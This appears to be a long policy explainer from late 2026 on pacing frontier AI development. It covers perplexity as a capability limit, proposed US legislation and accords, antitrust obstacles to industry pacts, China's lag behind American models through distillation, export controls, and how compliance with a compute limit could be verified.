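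Pachocki argues that perplexity has lasted as a measure while benchmarks have not. Nobody would test GPT-2 on today's benchmarks, and by the time of GPT-4, models had nearly reached the top scores on the tests from GPT-2's day, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. A company can also measure perplexity during pretraining, before it knows what the finished model can do. Perplexity also reflects progress in the same way whether people or AI thought of the improvement.

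His colleague Boaz Barak summarised the danger it is meant to track as a loop in which clever ideas make the number smaller, a smaller number means a better model, and better models are better at coming up with clever ideas.

### What perplexity misses

The number describes only the pretrained model. Teaching a model to reason step by step through reinforcement learning makes it far more capable but does not change the perplexity of the pretrained model it started from. Pachocki himself lists this among the measure's weaknesses.

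OpenAI's own figures show how large the omission is. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In those years, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and to work as agents. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the measure is more informative about 2026, but a company that reached an agreed limit could move its chips to reinforcement learning.

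Comparing companies is also difficult because developers use different test texts and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte, which is 0.29 for both.

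With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft has already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, splitting the text the same way. The model scored 0.819, which Suleyman described as roughly comparable to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This shows that companies can compare their models directly if they share a test. However, OpenAI's test consists of its own internal code, so a model trained mainly on other material would look weaker than it is.

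Companies normally want a low log-perplexity, and a developer can get one dishonestly by letting test material into the training data. If the score were used to set a limit, a company near the line would instead want its model to look worse. It could evade the limit by reporting an earlier version of the model or choosing a test on which the model does badly. To prevent this, an outside evaluator would need to run a secret test on the weights the company actually uses.

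Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, but it is above zero because some text is unpredictable. If it were 0.6 for OpenAI's code (an illustrative figure), going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third. Small late improvements could therefore matter more than larger early ones, so a limit that allows only small improvements might be looser than it looks.

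Finally, the score doesn't show which abilities will appear at which level. Mowshowitz thinks the drop in log-perplexity may not have caused the jump in mathematics, since the models were improving in many ways at once. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes partly from how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that it had little test data. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

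Most people who study pacing still welcomed it as one measure among several. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, thinks it is better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. According to Diario TI, Amodei also called it a step towards a common measure, but Anthropic hasn't published its own scores. Mowshowitz thinks this may be for legal reasons, because the company is in the quiet period after its share listing until 14 December.

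### Amodei's five principles for a law

In November Amodei combined most of these instruments in an outline for federal legislation. He argues that AI needs binding rules, as aviation and medicines do, because one company that breaks the rules could endanger everybody.

| Principle | What the law would require | What critics would change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security when they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publish serious incidents | Lifland supports it as it stands |
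| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security; the government can block a release, training or internal use | Lifland supports it but expects disputed decisions whatever the procedure |
| Embedded evaluators | All frontier companies give independent experts roughly employee-like access | Lifland supports it |
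| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency can extend | Lifland wants a longer wait |
| Pacing the frontier | The government can block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safety and security | Lifland would cap research compute |

The first principle goes further than existing law mainly because it would apply earlier. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it concentrates on models that companies release. Amodei would have the duty begin with training. The difference matters for the July attack because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

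Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go further and that companies should stay open to lawsuits. He would let federal law override state law on everyday questions such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety, but on frontier AI he would allow this only for matters the federal law already covers.

Other critics doubt that slower development is enough, or that Anthropic sincerely wants it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded by calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever it calls for in its essays. Anthropic's earlier draft bill, which would have overridden some state rules, supports his claim.

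Until a law passes, Anthropic's measures are not binding. Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. As Mowshowitz notes, the company told investors in its prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Companies have legal reasons to word a prospectus cautiously, but this statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals can rely on Anthropic's promises.

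### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal law that limits the speed of AI development. The closest thing to a national policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

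The accord has four layers. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

All six companies have now accepted some outside scrutiny under the accord, which is useful for embedded evaluators. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose who checks it and how, so two clean audits may not mean the same thing. The accord also contains no compute cap, threshold or waiting period. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and Altman has suggested discussing perplexity at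 those meetings.

The same day, Trump signed an executive order telling the government to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Congress could later use that definition to decide which companies a law covers. A broad definition would cover many ordinary products, while a narrow one might miss the systems critics fear.

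In Congress, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. It is much simpler than Amodei's outline, but somebody would still have to decide when a system is too powerful for people to control, which nobody can determine from perplexity, compute or today's tests. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Amodei supports three other bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, as part of his answer to competition with China, but they wouldn't slow American companies directly.

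The new Congress may be more willing to act. Democrats made large gains in the November elections, and some lawmakers are discussing a special Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Trump still opposes broad limits, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a law that truly slows AI development probably needs either his consent or substantial Republican support.

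### Pacts between competitors

Companies could agree on limits among themselves, as Pachocki proposes, but antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially suspicious of agreements to restrict output, and a promise by rivals to release better models more slowly closely resembles one.

AI companies that agreed to slow down may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because antitrust law doesn't let competitors justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers for agreeing to hold back equipment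 that would reduce exhaust pollution, and they settled the same year. AI companies would claim to be delaying something dangerous, not something that protected the public, but a court would still see rivals agreeing not to compete on progress.

The antitrust risk depends on the measure. A company that adopts a waiting period on its own has made no agreement with competitors. Shared testing methods are easier to defend, since many industries set technical standards together and customers benefit from them. A common cap on compute, or a joint promise not to train beyond a certain log-perplexity, comes much closer to restricting output. *Coordinated Pausing* identified antitrust law as a particular obstacle to its scheme, and the risk is greatest in the versions where companies promise one another to stop.

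The White House can't remove the antitrust risk by approving a pact between AI companies. A president can discourage the Justice Department from suing, but states and injured customers can still sue, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Only Congress can grant a lasting exemption. The alternative is to put the limits into law, as in the last version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. Companies that obey the same legal limits don't need an agreement with each other.

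## Would China or other rivals overtake?

By Amodei's own account, American companies can slow down alone only by as much as they lead. If they slow by more, he wrote in September, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", meaning projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes the passage. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out any moratorium because it would cost the United States its edge over China, according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state outlet's article that cites Reuters. The race argument has four steps:

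1. The United States slows its frontier companies.
2. Chinese companies keep their present speed.
3. They catch up and take the lead.
4. The dangers that justified the slowdown return, now in the hands of developers who take less care.

Someone who believes every warning about AI can still accept this argument. If step 2 holds, the American lead is L months, and American progress slows to a fraction p of its old speed, China catches up after L ÷ (1 − p) months.

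| American speed during the slowdown | Months until China draws level, with a 7-month lead | With a 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 7 | 14 |
| Half speed | 14 | 28 |
| 80% of full speed | 35 | 70 |

In every row, the frontier can fall behind its old schedule by exactly the length of the lead before China overtakes. A seven-month lead is too short for the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment research, but a 14-month lead leaves room for one year. Both leads appear in serious estimates, which differ on whether Chinese companies could keep advancing without American models to learn from. Step 2 assumes they could. mtslive points out in *America First* that if they couldn't, racing to keep up wouldn't let them overtake when the leader slows.

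### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, the research institute behind the capabilities index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. AISI's estimate of four to seven months compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, and only on cyber skills. The two comparisons overlap because most Chinese companies release the weights of their best models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations cites a joint US–UK government assessment that put Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, about six months behind in cyber skills. Moonshot had claimed that the model was comparable to the best American ones.

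*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, calls figures like these backward-looking. They measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, and the follower may need much longer than that to reach today's frontier. If the leader has recently doubled its pace, a follower seven months behind would need 14 months at the leader's old speed. The measured gap also jumps whenever either side releases a model, even if both are improving steadily.

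Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The ChinaTalk analysis therefore adds about two months to the American lead. The lead may also be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, as Chinese companies face export controls and a crackdown on copying.

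### What a follower gains from the leader

The copying is mostly distillation, in which a developer prompts one model and trains another on its answers. Developers often do this legitimately. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of companies that make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when competitors distill their models in violation of the terms of service.

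Distillation saves a follower much of the cost of reinforcement learning. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, the leader pays for all 100 to get one success to learn from. After training, the model solves such problems easily, and a follower can buy a worked answer for the price of one attempt. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own most powerful model.

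The scale of distillation has grown quickly. In April, AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had reported three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic had reported more than 180 million messages to five companies in five months. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass collection. Anthropic says the data that distillers collect has fallen by 90–99%, at a possible cost to the company of 5–7% of revenue.

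This may not last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because many of the commands run on the user's own computer, where the user sees them. It is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, and MiniMax, one of the three companies in Toner's account, concentrated on it.

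ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream, because a follower gains in other ways too. It can adopt efficiency methods the leader has proved, and buy training environments and specialised data months later at a much lower price. It can also hire people, read what they publish, or steal from the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that news of a breakthrough helps other laboratories by showing that the goal is reachable. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

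### Thirteen months without drafting

ChinaTalk's figure for a China that couldn't draft, 13 to 14 months behind, builds on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank:

1. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how abilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
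3. Experiments that DeepSeek published on distilling its own R1 model suggest that distillation wins back about 6.5 months.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, though Hindustan Times gives a shorter starting gap of three to six months. The second step depends on the compute ratio, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the American advantage at only about fivefold, based on 2025 spending. The third step is the weakest because there is little evidence for it.

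The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats China's steady lag as a sign of copying. The steady lag is weak evidence of that, because a constant ratio of Chinese to American compute would also produce one. The AI Futures Project expects the gap to hold for roughly that reason. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's gains and credits changes to the model's design. Much of the evidence against the Chinese companies comes from Anthropic, which is asking Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation.

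Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese outlet that paraphrased his reasoning: distillation would at best keep closing the gap and would make it difficult "to truly surpass" Claude. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. His ban suggests that Chinese companies may not always depend on distillation. A slowdown of several years would give them time, and a strong reason, to learn to lead.

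Qian doubts that China's other advantages would matter much during a shorter slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is short of the chips that would use it. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. More importantly, she says, nobody she asked in Washington could say how long a lead the United States would need before it could pace development, so "get ahead first" can be used to postpone pacing indefinitely.

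### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

If Chinese companies do rely on American models, the effect of a slowdown depends on what it restricts. ChinaTalk expects that limits on compute, or on using AI to automate research, would take away a good part of the US lead but probably not all of it. In the Institute for Progress figures, a 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings. If those are worth 13 months, each is worth 3.25, so giving up half the compute would shorten the 13-month lead by 3.25 months. The lead left after Chinese companies draft behind American models depends on whether they always win back half the gap or always win back 6.5 months.

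| Compute that American laboratories keep | Lead from compute alone | Lead if drafting wins back half | Lead if drafting wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

This rough calculation supports ChinaTalk's conclusion for moderate cuts, but not for very deep ones. It leaves out AI's own contribution to research. If that contribution has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, as METR believes, giving it up would slow research more than the table suggests.

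Delaying public releases should shrink the American lead much less. If Chinese companies gain six months by learning from released American models, and American companies hold each model back for six months longer, Chinese companies have six months' less material. American companies would continue their own research, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or widen. But the delay wouldn't slow that research, and it wouldn't protect the lead if someone stole the unreleased model, as Christiano fears.

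ChinaTalk concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate AI. That holds for a slowdown of about a year, but the AI Futures Project thinks the work needs many years, and no estimate of the US lead over China is that long.

Chinese developers' dependence on American advances also weakens the case for racing. Hindustan Times compares the follower to a water-skier, who speeds up when the boat does but never overtakes it. On that view, faster American progress also speeds up progress in Chinese models, most of which are free to download. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a forecast by the think tank IAPS that a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos by February 2027, ten months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

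Step 4, that China would take less care, is also disputable. Anthropic says Chinese developers release near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse. But in 2023 Chinese companies delayed releases for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and processed the first approvals, a stronger intervention than any the United States had made by then. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking on ChinaTalk, says the tests that followed overwhelmingly concern political and social content. China could use the same system to check for dangerous cyber abilities, but whether it will is unknown.

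### Rivals in the same country

The race argument is stronger between American companies than between countries. Hindustan Times reports that America's technology giants each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, so Google could keep advancing if Anthropic slowed down, even if it could not learn from Claude. The American companies' leads over one another are also shorter, rarely more than a few months by Amodei's account. When Anthropic postponed its pretraining run, Google and OpenAI had no obligation to wait, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

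Sihao Huang, who studies Chinese AI, told 80,000 Hours that engineers at a company such as DeepMind don't wake up thinking about Chinese benchmarks, because their biggest competition is "the folks down the streets" at Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right, much of the pressure on a company comes from rivals that one government could slow all at once. Chinese companies might not gain much from such a slowdown. According to ChinaTalk, American companies would lose revenue, but the money wouldn't necessarily go to China.

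### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they discussed it in their regular trade negotiations for the first time, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which differ mainly in that the American one uses Trump's term "Super Intelligence".

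Before Trump's return visit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. He wanted them to share ways of testing advanced models and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying this had "nothing to do with competition". The agreement doesn't limit how fast either country develops its models.

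Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents before the channel could operate. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. An agent that breaks into computers in the other country is a likely reason to use the channel. The channel also depends on governments admitting incidents, and Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests, based on China's conduct over COVID-19, that Beijing might respond to a major incident by becoming secretive.

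Beijing is no more enthusiastic about pacing than Trump is. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Sputnik, said companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Such critics can point to Amodei's support for export controls.

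### The call by heads of state

Other governments have sought wider cooperation. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued on 21 September, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, called for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also called for governments to develop common standards and report serious incidents to one another, and for UN members to explore an international institution that could "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

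The call by Singapore, the EU and other nations doesn't ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. It isn't binding and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders who signed can therefore offer a forum, but they can't limit the companies at the frontier without the United States and China, the two governments that matter most.

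### Export controls instead of an agreement

The United States can also lengthen its lead without China's consent by slowing Chinese AI development. It already restricts sales of advanced chips, and on 19 November a new rule extended these controls to certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

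The rule may already be having an effect. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, due in November, was late, and that one source said the new restrictions could delay it into 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects anti-distillation measures to be felt sooner than the chip rule, because they affect updates to existing models, while the rule affects the large pretraining runs behind new ones.

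Export controls have limits as a substitute for an agreement. The White House says Moonshot got around them by training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. The controls also encourage China to build its own supply. Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it may legally buy from Nvidia as it tries to develop its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. Triolo calls 2027 critical for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, American pressure will be much less effective. In the meantime, the controls give time for pacing only if American companies use the longer lead to slow down.

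### Checking that another country complies

A slowdown of many years would need an agreement that each side could check. Compute is the natural thing to limit, because chips are easier to track than ideas. A system of inspection could work like this:

1. Each country declares its large data centres and the chips in them.
2. Inspectors compare the declarations with chip makers' sales records, satellite images, electricity use and what they find on visits.
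3. During each training run, the company saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, with the data and settings it used.
4. Inspectors choose an interval at random, repeat that stretch of training, and check that the result closely matches the next saved copy.

Repeating a stretch of training can show that a declared run was what the company claimed, but it can't reveal an undeclared run. Detecting those depends on counting chips. The count doesn't have to be perfect, because at 3.25 months per doubling of compute, a country that secretly had 10% more compute than it declared would gain only about two weeks. A country that hid as much as it declared would gain more than three months.

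Smuggled chips, chips rented in a third country and chips made in China are the hardest to count. Only Chinese companies and officials know exactly how many Huawei processors the country produces. The verification hardware that Brakel wants governments to fund would help less with Chinese-made chips, because a device inside American chips would provide no information about them.

Better training methods are even harder to police, since a team can find one with few chips and record it in a notebook. Inspectors with enough access to detect such methods would also see the secrets that each side most wants to protect. Some arms control agreements have been easier to verify than others. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites to confirm the destruction of missiles, which they could count. The 1972 ban on biological weapons included no inspections, and the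 Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing it.

Even if inspectors could verify a limit perfectly, the United States and China would still have to agree on its level. An equal cap would require the United States to give up its 16-fold advantage, while equal proportional cuts would require China to agree to stay behind. In 1922 Japan accepted a naval treaty that allowed it three tons of battleship for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. China might accept a lasting disadvantage only if it feared the technology more than it feared American dominance, and nothing its government has said since September suggests that it does.
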